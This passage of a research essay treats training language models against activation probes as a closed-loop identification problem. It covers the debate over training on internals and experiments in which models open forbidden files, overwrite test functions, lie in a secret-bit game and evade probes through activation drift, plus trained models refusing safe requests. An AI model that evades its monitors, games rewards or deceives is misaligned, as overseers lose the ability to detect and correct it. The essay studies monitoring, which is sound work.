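Just as the estimate in the thermostat example mixed the boiler's behaviour with the thermostat's, the slope here mixes the probe's response to misalignment with the trainer's choice of λ. The score falls while misalignment rises whenever λ is between cσm²/(σm² + σe²) and c, or between 0.5 and 1 with these numbers. An instrumental variable would have to change m across runs without shifting e. Randomising the penalty does not guarantee this, because λ appears in both shifts.

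Even at λ = 0.8, the penalty does some good, since misalignment rises by 0.2 instead of 1.0. The score is 1.6 lower than in a run without the penalty, and half of that difference is a real reduction in misalignment. In general, the real share is σm²/(σm² + σe²), so a more accurate probe makes the penalty more effective and easier to interpret. It is a mistake to compare the score with its value before training and treat the whole fall as real.

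Testing how well the probe's scores rank misalignment would not expose the mistake. Training doesn't change the variances of misalignment (m) and error (e), and the two remain independent within each checkpoint, so the correlation between score and misalignment is 0.71 both before and after training. Misalignment and error become correlated only across checkpoints, because the average of one falls as the average of the other rises.

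Wong and colleagues observed something that resembles the predicted shift in e. In their early experiments, probes that averaged over all tokens or read only the last one were very sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training. On this interpretation, length would carry reproducible error, and longer responses would have a favourable error. This is weak evidence for the predicted shift, because Wong and colleagues mention it to explain why they chose a different probe, and responses can lengthen for reasons unrelated to the probe.

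### What a given score means after training

A developer might try to correct for the probe's errors by tabulating, before training, the expected misalignment at each score. With the numbers above, the expected misalignment would be half the score, because on average half of any high score is error. A response that scores 1, for example, has an expected m of 0.5.

Training can make this table wrong. Consider only the responses that share one score. The penalty λs is the same for all of them, so it has no effect on their relative probabilities. The task's payment cm does differ, and it favours the responses that are more misaligned than their score suggests. Within the group, training therefore multiplies probabilities by exp(ηcm), and the expected m at that score rises by

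ηc·Var(m|s)

where Var(m|s) is the variance of m among responses with the same score. For independent normal variables it equals σm²σe²/(σm² + σe²), here 0.5. The earlier results agree with this. After training the average score is −0.6, for which the old table predicts an average misalignment of −0.3. The true average is +0.2, higher by 0.5.

The same argument works when m is either 0 or 1. Suppose the probe is calibrated before training, so 30% of the responses with a score of 0.3 are bad. With η = c = 1, training multiplies the odds of a bad response in that group by e^1, or about 2.72, which raises the share of bad responses to 54%.

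The table stays correct in two cases. If c = 0, the task doesn't reward misbehaviour, so nothing favours the worse responses within a group. If Var(m|s) = 0, the score determines m exactly, so no response in the group is worse than another. For c = 0 and λ = 0.8, the average score falls by 1.6 and misalignment by 0.8, as the table predicts. So in this model a developer can safely train on an imperfect probe and read its calibrated score afterwards, as long as the rest of the reward doesn't depend on misalignment.

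The formula doesn't include λ, so the table is also wrong when nobody trains on the probe. With λ = 0, the task alone raises misalignment by 1.0, and the table shows a rise of 0.5, which is in the right direction but too small. Adding the penalty lowers the score without correcting the table, and at λ = 0.8 the table shows an improvement that hasn't happened.

If training acts by exponential reweighting, any penalty that the trainer calculates from the score alone cancels, even when the distributions aren't normal or m and e aren't independent. The expression ηc·Var(m|s) is exact for normal distributions and otherwise an approximation for small η.

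### What the Gaussian model leaves out

The variance σe² must include only reproducible error, since training can't select for a monitor's random errors. m and e are also unlikely to be independent. If γ is their covariance on the starting model, m shifts by η[(c − λ)σm² − λγ] and e shifts by η[(c − λ)γ − λσe²]. A negative covariance means that the probe tends to score the worst responses too low. In the main example, a covariance of −0.5 triples the rise in misalignment from 0.2 to 0.6, while the score still falls by 0.3. With a covariance of +0.5, misalignment falls by 0.2 and the score by 0.9. Whether misalignment rises or falls can therefore depend on γ, which the developer would have to estimate from labelled responses.

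Normal distributions also have light tails, so extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies a reward that is the sum of true utility and an error, under a KL penalty. If the error is independent of utility and has light tails, the optimal policy gains utility, and the gain can become arbitrarily large. If the error has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards with almost no gain in utility. For a probe penalty, the danger would be a small set of responses with extremely low scores. Passing the score through a sigmoid rules out heavy tails, but not everyone does this. Wolf and colleagues, for example, used the probe's raw output as the reward for valid exercises.

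Reweighting changes only how often the model gives each response. Weight updates can do more, because a change learned on one prompt affects the answers to others. A real training run may also stop far from the optimum that the formula describes. Finally, estimates of σe² and γ miss any type of response absent from the test data, like the omissions that the partial probe scored at zero.

Training may also change the activations. In the model, each response's error e stays fixed, which is realistic only if the probe reads a frozen copy. The setup of Wolf and colleagues comes closest to this, because the model being trained can't raise its reward by altering the activations that the probe reads. When Fel and colleagues let gradients flow through the probe, activations grew until some tokens passed a size limit beyond which the training procedure ignored them. The penalty no longer corrected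 those tokens directly, so a low loss could mean that the activations had left the region where it applied. With a frozen copy, the size of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of the starting model's, although a second model, Mistral, lost more of its monitorability in the final layers. Even so, after extended training the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were of little use.

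## When data from a feedback loop cannot identify the system

In the thermostat example, least squares gave the wrong slope, but an engineer who had noted the dial settings could still compute θ exactly from the records. If nobody ever moves the dial, both averages in the engineer's ratio are zero, so the ratio is undefined and cannot be used to find θ. The first problem is called bias, and the second, in which the records fit several values of θ equally well, is called non-identifiability. Enqvist lists these as separate difficulties of closed-loop data. A better method can remove bias, but making a system identifiable requires different data or outside knowledge.

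### Two systems with the same records

Suppose a quantity y, such as the deviation of a temperature from its target, changes from one step to the next like this:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t)

Here a is the share of a deviation that persists, b is the effect of the controller's input u, and e is fresh noise, unrelated to anything that came before. The controller pushes against the deviation with a fixed gain k:

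u(t) = −k·y(t)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y(t) = (a − bk)·y(t−1) + e(t)

The records depend on a and b only through the combination a − bk. With k = 0.8, two very different systems give the same value:

| | a | b | a − bk at k = 0.8 | a − bk at k = 0.4 | a − bk at k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| System 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

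Given the same starting value and the same noise, the two systems produce identical records at k = 0.8. Without the controller, a deviation in System 1 shrinks by 10% per step, while one in System 2 grows by 30% per step. An engineer who has only records from k = 0.8 can't tell whether it is safe to switch the controller off.

Every pair of a and b on the line a = 0.5 + 0.8b fits these records. Gustavsson and colleagues, who give this example, point out that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help determine which pair is correct. If a were known, b could be calculated from the equation.

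Software may return a single pair anyway. Least squares with a slight penalty on large estimates picks the point on the line closest to zero, about a = 0.30 and b = −0.24, which gives b the wrong sign. The records determine only the line, so the choice of point on it comes entirely from the penalty.

Testing the estimate on fresh records doesn't expose the problem, because every pair on the line predicts them equally well as long as k stays at 0.8. Gustavsson and colleagues show this for linear systems in general. If the controller is linear, fixed and free of noise, anyone can add a multiple of the controller's equation to the model's equation without changing the relation between input and output. To establish from the records that the system was identifiable, an engineer must therefore already know the system's order, meaning how many past values affect the present one. They also note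 that if maximum likelihood fails to identify the system, no other method based on the same inputs and outputs will succeed.

In the 1970s, "identifiability" meant that estimates converge to the true system, as Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers explain in *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016). Today it usually describes a set of models in which different parameters give different predictors. Data are informative if they can distinguish those predictors, which is a separate property that depends on the experiment. In *Identification and the Information Matrix* (2009), Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues likewise require both properties. In the current sense, the model with a and b is identifiable, since the two systems would react differently to an arbitrary input, but records from a single gain are not informative. In the older sense, the system is unidentifiable under that experiment.

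### What restores identifiability

The records at k = 0.8 are useless for separating a from b because u is always the same multiple of y. Anything that breaks this fixed relation can help tell them apart.

The most reliable remedy is an external reference signal r, added to the controller's command so that u(t) = −k·y(t) + r(t). The loop then becomes

y(t) = (a − bk)·y(t−1) + b·r(t−1) + e(t)

and b appears on its own as the effect of r. The signal has to vary enough. Engineers call a signal persistently exciting of order m if no fixed weighted sum of m successive values is always zero. A constant signal has order 1, because the difference between two successive values is always zero. A sine wave has order 2, because any two successive values determine the next. White noise is persistently exciting of every order. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that a system is identifiable under any linear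 feedback if it has as many independent external signals as inputs, each persistently exciting of every finite order, and if the loop contains a delay.

An engineer can identify the system without an external signal by switching between controllers. For System 1, the records give a − 0.8b = 0.5 at k = 0.8 and a − 0.4b = 0.7 at k = 0.4. System 2 would have given 0.9 instead of 0.7 at k = 0.4. Subtracting the first System 1 equation from the second gives 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Two suitably different controllers are enough for a system with one input and one output, but a system with three inputs and one output needs at least four.

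The controllers must also differ enough for the data to give a precise estimate of b. With 10,000 records at each gain, the standard error of b is about 0.03 for gains of 0.8 and 0.4. For gains of 0.8 and 0.79, it is about 1.2, more than twice the true value of b. The system is identifiable in both experiments, but the second estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

A delay can help even if the gain never changes. If the controller reacts one step late, so that u(t) = −k·y(t−1), the loop becomes

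y(t) = a·y(t−1) − bk·y(t−2) + e(t)

and a and bk now have separate coefficients. A more complex controller has the same effect. One that reacts to both the present and the previous value, u(t) = −k₁·y(t) − k₂·y(t−1), gives a coefficient of a − bk₁ on y(t−1) and −bk₂ on y(t−2). The second coefficient reveals b, and the first then reveals a.

*Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact conditions for identifying a system when the controller is fixed, linear and noise-free and there is no external signal. The delay and the controller's order must be large enough for the model, and larger still if the controller cancels part of the noise's memory. The late thermostat cancelled the carried-over shock completely, so identifying the system required outside knowledge despite the delay.

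Gevers and colleagues prove a trade-off between the two main remedies, in which a more complex controller reduces how rich the external signal has to be. If the controller is complex enough, the noise already in the loop is enough. This matters because the easiest test signals to use are often sums of a few sine waves, which may not be rich enough by themselves.

The remedies needn't reduce accuracy. Gustavsson and colleagues looked for the most informative experiment on a first-order system whose output variance had to stay below a limit. One optimal design used feedback to reduce the variance as far as possible, then added white noise until the variance reached the limit. Another switched between two proportional controllers, using each half the time. Except in a special case, no input chosen without feedback did as well.

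### Three ways to use the records

Once the data are informative, an engineer can analyse them in three ways. Suppose the engineer adds a pulse of 1 to the controller's command in System 1, with k = 0.8, and repeats this many times. Averaging the responses removes the noise and leaves:

| Step | Reference, r | Input, u | Output, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.25 |

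The **direct method** ignores the feedback and the reference signal, and fits y(t) to y(t−1) and u(t−1) in the raw data as if they came from an open loop. It works with any controller, however complicated, and Enqvist notes that its accuracy is optimal if the model can describe both the system and the noise. If the noise model is wrong, the bias described earlier returns.

The **indirect method** uses r and y to estimate the whole loop, then removes the controller's effect by calculation. In the table, y rises to 0.5 one step after the pulse, so b = 0.5. It then halves at each step, so a − bk = 0.5. With k = 0.8, a must be 0.9. An engineer who wrongly believes k is 0.9 gets a = 0.95.

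The **joint input-output method** treats u and y as two outputs of the loop, both driven by r and the noise. It estimates how each responds to r and works out the system from the two responses. From the table, the first step gives b = 0.5, and the second gives 0.25 = 0.5a − 0.4b, so a = 0.9. The engineer doesn't need to know k. A common version, the two-stage method, first predicts u from r and then fits y to the predicted input, which contains no noise from the feedback. The ratio E[ry]/E[ru] from the thermostat example is a simple case of the joint method.

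Enqvist warns that the indirect and joint methods are typically less precise than the direct method with a good noise model. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) puts the common approaches into one framework and shows that most of them correspond to different ways of parameterising the system and its noise, so the choice between them depends largely on what the engineer is prepared to assume. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that the direct and indirect methods identify a system under the same conditions, so the choice of method doesn't make up for uninformative data.

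### A reference signal in a nonlinear system

In a linear system, the effects of the reference signal and the noise add, so averaging over the noise leaves only the effect of the reference. This fails in a nonlinear system. Suppose a controller reacts to the square of its measurement. If the true output is x and the measurement noise is v, it reacts to (x + v)² instead of x², a difference of 2xv + v². If v averages to zero and is unrelated to x, the first term also averages to zero, but the second averages to the variance of the noise, and collecting more records does not remove it.

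Meroi and colleagues analyse this for a general nonlinear system with a known controller. Their indirect method learns how the output responds to the reference signal, but the signal driving the system also contains the controller's reaction to noise. To first order in the noise, the resulting error averages to zero for any given reference signal. A second-order bias remains, which depends on how curved the responses of the system and the controller are. Halving a small noise would cut this bias to about a quarter. The direct method's error, by contrast, is correlated with its input even at first order. In their experiments, the indirect method did better than direct methods when the reference signal was weak and feedback had correlated the input with the noise.

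They prove that the estimate converges to the true system only in the linear case, and they caution that a high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee a small bias, because a strongly curved system can amplify even a small amount of noise. Language models are highly nonlinear, so if these methods were applied to them, even a well-designed external signal would lack the guarantee it has in a linear loop.

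### One score, two unknowns

A probe's average score has the same problem as a − bk. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Let m be the share of a model's responses that are bad, let g be the probe's average score on bad responses (its sensitivity), and suppose good responses score 0. Then

average score = g·m

Before training, 80% of responses are bad and the probe gives each of them a score of 1, so the average score is 0.8. After training, the average is 0.1. This could mean that the bad share fell to 0.1 while the probe's sensitivity stayed at 1, which would be a large improvement. It fits equally well with a bad share of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.125, in which case the model misbehaves as often as before and the probe barely detects it. In terms of s = m + e, the average error is (g − 1)m, which is 0 in the first case and −0.7 in the second.

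Individual scores can distinguish 10% of responses at a score of 1 from 80% at 0.125, but they may not be enough to tell how often the model misbehaves, because the probe may have stopped detecting most kinds of bad response while still giving 1 to the rest. If 80% of responses are bad and the probe catches one in eight of them, then 10% of all responses score 1 and the others score 0. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time and always gets caught would produce exactly the same scores. More responses from the same model would narrow the uncertainty about the average score, but not about which case is true.

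Someone therefore has to supply responses already known to be good or bad. If the known bad responses still score 1 on average, the sensitivity is intact and the bad share is 0.1. If they average 0.125, the bad share is 0.8. The known responses serve as the external signal, because whoever chose them set m independently of the score.

In practice good responses also score above zero. If their average score is f, then

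m = (average score − f)/(g − f)

and the developer needs good examples as well as bad ones. With an average score of 0.1 and f = 0.05, a sensitivity of 1 gives a bad share of about 5%, and a sensitivity of 0.125 gives about 67%. A nearly blind probe also makes the estimate very imprecise. If the developer can determine g only to within 0.025 of 0.125, the bad share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. When g equals f, the score contains no information about m, and the formula gives 0/0 or no solution.

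This works only if the examples are bad in the same ways as the trained model's own responses. The partial probe described earlier, for example, gives omissions a score of 0, but it would show full sensitivity if tested only on outright lies.

### A truth probe that inverted

A probe can also be ambiguous from the moment someone fits it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, which the prompt assigns to the two values. Jayabahu drew new letters for every trial so that a probe couldn't succeed just by reading which letter the model was about to write.

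A developer who wants a truth probe might fit it to honest behaviour, which here means ally trials. On those trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so the labels could represent either one, just as many pairs could produce the single coefficient in the records at k = 0.8. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer will rank the trials in the reverse order of the truth.

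Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every evaluated trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, because the two labels are opposites on rival trials and their AUROCs must add up to 1. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth in all three runs. A developer who saw only the first figure might have concluded that training had taught the model to hide the truth, even though a linear probe could still recover it.

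This experiment shows that a probe's performance can collapse because of the data used to fit it. It doesn't show feedback damaging a probe, because nobody trained the model against the probe. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the probe failures other researchers have reported.

Aliasing doesn't determine whether a probe inverts. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value in every trial, regardless of the secret bit. Probes fitted on their ally trials did not invert, and scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. In several of the models whose probes did invert at the final layer, ally-fitted probes had ranked the truth perfectly at earlier layers. When the labels fit two readings equally well, the outcome depends on factors such as how strongly each quantity shows up in the activations and which solutions the fitting procedure favors. Similarly, the penalty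 on large estimates determined which pair (a, b) the software returned.

Testing a probe on additional examples of honest behaviour doesn't show whether it can detect deception. In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. For one version of the instructions, a newly fitted probe and one carried over from another version both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986. Across all 14 versions of the instructions, newly fitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the old probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A developer who refitted the probe for each version could have mistaken changes in the probe for changes in the model.

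But refitting the probe sometimes works better than keeping the old one. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, probes carried over from the original task scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 in the later layers.

The experiment is limited evidence for the remedy. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. In the main task the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. Being able to read the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it, and pushing the lying Gemma model's activations along the direction found by the better probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The remedy also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has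 caught deceiving.

### Where the analogy with control fails

Even without control theory, it is clear that a probe's average score can't determine both the probe's sensitivity and the model's rate of misbehaviour, whether the system is linear or not. Control theory's remedies are harder to transfer, because the theorems behind them concern a fixed system with constant parameters. A controller changes the inputs to that system, whereas training on a probe's score changes the model itself.

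Switching controllers worked because a and b stayed the same while k changed, so the second gain added an equation without adding an unknown. A developer who trains a second model with a weaker probe penalty gets another average score, but the new model has its own sensitivity and rate of misbehaviour. If the two runs end with scores of 0.1 and 0.3, the developer has two equations and four unknowns. Comparing checkpoints within one run has the same problem.

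Reading activations from a frozen copy makes the comparison closer, but g can still change because it is an average over the bad responses that the current model writes. For example, g falls if training replaces lies with omissions that the probe misses.

Varied prompts don't automatically provide excitation either. An engineer who adds a reference signal knows its value at every step, whereas a developer who adds thousands of new prompts gets more varied behaviour and more scores but still doesn't know which responses were bad. Without that knowledge, the developer can't use the variation to separate g from m.

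Opening the feedback loop is easier for a developer than for many engineers. According to Enqvist, engineers use closed-loop data because the system may be unstable without its controller, because stopping normal operation may cost too much, or because the feedback is part of the system. A developer can pause training, save a checkpoint and run it on any text as often as necessary without changing its weights. The measurement loop is then open, and g and m stay constant for a given set of prompts. But the developer still lacks a reliable label for each response, which for subtle deception may be much harder to obtain than a thermometer reading.

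## The routes by which a probe's score changes the model

A probe's score can fall because the model behaves better or because the probe has become worse at detecting bad behaviour. Which explanation is right depends partly on the route by which the score reaches the model's weights. Some researchers hold that developers should not train on internal measurements by any route. Others think the routes differ enough that only experiments can show whether any are acceptable, and several groups had run such experiments by late 2026.

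### The argument against training on internals

The best-known version of this argument comes from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky writes that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers may train on a model's final outputs, but never on how the model arrived at them or on the tools that reveal this. Mowshowitz called breaking the rule "the most forbidden technique".

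Applied to probes, the argument has four premises:

1. A probe's score can fall because the model stops misbehaving, or because it misbehaves in a form that the probe doesn't detect.
2. Training favours a lower score whatever the cause, so it produces some of each.
3. Developers rely on the probe to find out when the model misbehaves.
4. A blind probe gives the same reassuring score as a working probe on a well-behaved model, so developers won't notice the loss.

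Because s = m + e, the score can fall through a drop in either m or e. A probe that no longer detects misbehaviour can therefore give the same average score as a working probe on a well-behaved model, which is the identifiability problem again. The disagreement is about how much training lowers each term, and whether developers would have another way to catch the misbehaviour.

Yudkowsky writes "partially" without specifying the proportions. In the Gaussian model of training on a probe, half of the penalty's effect on the score was a real reduction in misalignment. That share would have been 90% if the variance of the probe's error had been a ninth of the variance of misalignment. We need numbers like these to estimate how large the danger is, even if we can establish that it exists without them.

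### Replies to the argument

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both critics and agrees with them about today's language models, but denies that the argument holds for every learning system. He argues that the damage depends on whether updates driven by the score can change the part of the system that the detector reads. He uses compassion as an example. People feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. If that reward could change beliefs directly, people could feel better by ceasing to believe that the friend was suffering. Byrnes suggests that the brain largely avoids this because it stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways, so the reward trains desires and not beliefs.

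On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction about a system that already has two plans for deceiving someone, one that triggers the detector and one that doesn't. The separated design wouldn't create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward makes it more common. A plan that partly avoids detection could also earn some reward and lead, step by step, to one that avoids it completely. Separate updates therefore protect the detector's reading of any given plan, but they don't prevent the reward from favoring plans that the detector misses.

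Language models have no such separation, because the same weights both represent the situation and choose the next word. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested limiting the updates to the parameters responsible for desires, but conceded that a language model may not have any.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes a more general case for such research. Nanda points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that a model's internals may be the easiest place to specify certain properties, such as whether the model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also expects training to take the path of least resistance, so an intervention only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. Developers may lose little if training makes a lie detector unreliable,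 because Nanda doesn't think any existing one can be trusted yet.

A reader objected that the argument against training on internals is really an argument for keeping one detector out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations, but a developer who has trained on activations has nothing left to check. Nanda replied that training on some internals may leave others to check. Nonlinear probes may still work if linear ones fail, and training against a probe for one concept may leave probes for other concepts working. The reader also feared that companies would adopt any technique that seemed to stop reward hacking (gaming the grading) unless someone had already shown that it makes detectors fail. Nanda thought that others would easily run such tests.

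*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) gives a reason to expect a good ratio of real improvement to lost detection. If an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 attempts at a task as reward hacking, very few of the other 16 will be hacks that it missed. A trainer that rewards the unflagged attempts will therefore be reinforcing nearly all honest ones.

This is right about the first update, but later updates can change the proportions. Suppose 15 of the 16 unflagged attempts are honest and one is a missed hack. If the problem is so hard that the honest attempts all fail and earn 0 while the missed hack earns 1, exponential reweighting multiplies the odds of a missed hack against an honest attempt by e^η. At η = 3, there are about four missed hacks for every three honest attempts. If the honest attempts also earned 1, the odds would stay at 1 to 15. This calculation extends the earlier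 illustration and isn't a published result. It describes the same process as Byrnes's correction and suggests that the outcome depends both on the probe and on whether the model can succeed honestly.

### Two terms in the gradient

An exact calculation separates the routes. The average score in the earlier illustration was g·m, where m is the share of bad responses and g is the probe's average score on them. Both depend on the model's weights, because the weights determine which responses the model writes and also the activations that the probe reads. The product rule of calculus therefore gives the gradient of the average score as a sum of two terms. Fel and colleagues write it for a score at every token. With one score per response it becomes

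gradient of average score = E[ s · ∇log π ] + E[ ∇s ]

where π is the probability of the response, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E averages over the responses that the model writes.

The term with log π, called the selection term, changes which responses the model samples. It multiplies each response's score by the direction in weight space that would make that response more probable, so a step against it makes high-scoring responses rarer. It uses only the score's value, so it would be the same if a human had assigned that score.

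The term with ∇s, the activation term, changes the score of a fixed response. For a linear probe, s = w·x + b, so the gradient of the score with respect to the activation x is w. A step against this term pushes every activation in the direction −w, whatever the response contains. In the two-number example, the lying response D had the activation (4, 2) and w was (1, −1). Moving the activation by −w gives (3, 3), which lowers the score from +1 to −1 without requiring any change to the text.

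*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that training will favor this route when it is available. Reward hacking probably involves circuits throughout the network, and rebuilding them takes many updates. But a probe reads one direction at one layer, and gradient descent can rotate a single representation quickly.

A score is **attached** if the trainer lets gradients flow through it into the activations, and **detached** if the trainer uses it only as a number in the reward. In the **frozen copy** setup, the probe reads activations from an unchanging copy of the model as it processes text the trained model wrote.

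| Set-up | Network the probe reads | Selection term | Activation term | Can a fixed text's score change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | The model in training | Yes | Yes | Yes, training pushes it down |
| Detached | The model in training | Yes | Dropped | Yes, as a side effect |
| Frozen copy | An unchanging model | Yes | Zero | No |

Freezing the network makes the activation term zero, because a frozen copy's activations don't depend on the weights in training. Detaching the score only leaves the term out of the update. The term itself isn't zero, because the activations still depend on those weights. The selection term also still changes the weights, including those below the layer the probe reads, so the activations can drift from one update to the next, as Fel and colleagues stress.

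Some training has only the activation term. For example, Wehner and Fritz added a probe's score to the loss while fine-tuning a model on existing texts. The model sampled no responses during training, so the score could change the model only through its activations.

The decomposition is a mathematical identity, but it doesn't predict how large the side effects will be. It does show that the score can fall without the model having any motive to hide anything. Fel and colleagues therefore use "circumvention" instead of the more common "obfuscation", since gradients follow whatever path lowers the loss.

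### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards, or RLFR. One pair of probes finds factual claims in a long answer and estimates which are false. Each suspect claim then goes to the model in a separate context, where the model maintains, retracts or corrects it. A second pair of probes, reading a frozen copy of the starting model, scores the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by two grades, for legibility and for staying on topic, which the starting model gives as text. These grades help limit strange text that happens to score well, a problem that freezing the copy doesn't solve.

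After 360 training steps, the researchers tested whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 candidate interventions, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model, and the success rates were nearly the same. This comparison used a single training run and tested only how the probes rank candidate corrections of the same claim, but it means that a developer does not need to keep the frozen copy in memory after training.

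The probes that look for false claims also had to run on the trained model. At a fixed threshold, 85–88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56–61% of the false claims. Training never rewarded or penalised the model for these probes' scores, so the fact that they still worked is weaker evidence than the same result for the reward probes. The trained model also made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not lowered its error count by making fewer claims.

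Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the model could learn the desired behaviour more easily than it could learn to evade the probe, and add that further optimisation might change this. The model had an easy honest option, since it could retract a claim it doubted. The grader that supplied the probes' training labels also judged the final results, although the researchers checked its verdicts by hand.

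### The Countdown experiment

Fel and colleagues compared the routes directly. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The prompt gives only a range containing the target. The target itself is in a file the model is forbidden to open. The experimenters always made the target the lowest number in the range but did not tell the model. A correct first attempt earns a reward of 1, a correct second attempt 0.9, and failure 0. The model can get the full reward by opening the forbidden file or by noticing the pattern. Because the environment records every file the model opens, the experimenters could measure misbehaviour without relying on the probe.

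Under ordinary GRPO training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising a random direction in the activations made no difference.

The experimenters then penalised a probe's score by taking its highest value on any token at layer 19, standardising it within each group of 32 attempts, and subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. Some runs used an attached score and some a detached one. Others computed the score on a frozen model, here the larger Qwen3.6-35B rather than a copy of the starting model, with its own direction for cheating. All these methods almost eliminated file opening within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96–98%. Removing the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

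The change in behaviour carried over to a chess task that the models had not been trained on. The starting model opened a forbidden file in 30% of episodes, the model trained with ordinary GRPO did so in 99%, and the models trained with an internal score did so in at most 0.4%. The frozen-model version solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48–60% for the versions scored on their own activations. These figures don't come from the probe, so the fall in its score reflected better behaviour, even when the score was attached.

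The original probe's accuracy, however, differed greatly between the routes. With an attached score, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on good and on bad examples) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. With the other methods it stayed at 0.87–0.90. The same run can therefore produce good behaviour and a broken probe, and a developer who saw only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

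Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on an alarm threshold, so a uniform fall in scores would lower it. The Countdown figures alone aren't enough to determine how much of the damage comes from such a fall.

### The harmfulness experiment

In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues measured the probe by AUROC instead. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed, using prompts that asked for harmful help. The internal score was the only training signal apart from a KL penalty.

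The experimenters implemented the attached route with a method by Libon and colleagues, which adds a probe's score to the loss and refits the probe after every update. For the detached route, they penalized each token by the discounted sum of the harm scores that followed it. The score came from either a probe or a difference-of-means direction, which they computed on the current model or on a frozen copy of the starting model.

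Training on the frozen copy's score changed the models' behaviour the most. A separate grader scored the starting models at about 0.7 for harmfulness. Training on the frozen copy's score cut this to 0.01 for each model, while training on the attached probe's score left Mistral at 0.16 and Llama at 0.19. Using the frozen copy also led to more refusals of safe requests, 14–20% against 2–10%.

The experimenters tested the original probe by having each trained model process 1,000 held-out answers. Within 50 updates of attached training, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64. It made no difference whether they kept the training probe fixed or kept refitting it. When they used the same probe as a detached reward, AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86.

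| Original probe | No penalty | Attached | Detached | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, balanced accuracy | 0.98 (before training) | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmfulness, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

The attached and detached methods differed in more than the gradient, so the experimenters ran a further control. They started with a loss whose gradient reached the model only through the probabilities of its words, then added a penalty from a fixed probe on the model's own activations. With the penalty, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 rather than 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 rather than 0.84 on Llama.

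This is good evidence that the activation term causes most of the loss in probe performance in these settings. The harmfulness figures come from one training run per setting, but the pattern appears in both models and in Countdown, where each figure averages three runs. Refitting a linear probe recovered most of the lost performance in both experiments, so the concept was still detectable even though the original probe no longer detected it well.

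### A shift without the activation term

Wong and colleagues, including Nanda, found that detaching the score isn't enough to protect the probe, so the activation term doesn't cause all the damage. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems that it could hack by overwriting the function that tests its code. Passing the tests earned a reward of 3.0, and code that compiled earned 0.5. An activation probe on the current model triggered a penalty when its score crossed a threshold, and no gradients flowed through the score.

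They measured the two routes separately. To isolate the effect of the text, they ran the probe on the starting model's activations. To isolate the effect of the activations, they computed

representation drift = score on the trained model's activations − score on the starting model's activations

Suppose hacks score 0.80 before training, and the trained model writes hacks that score 0.26. If the new hacks score 0.50 on the starting model's activations, the change in text accounts for 0.30 of the fall and the drift accounts for the remaining 0.24.

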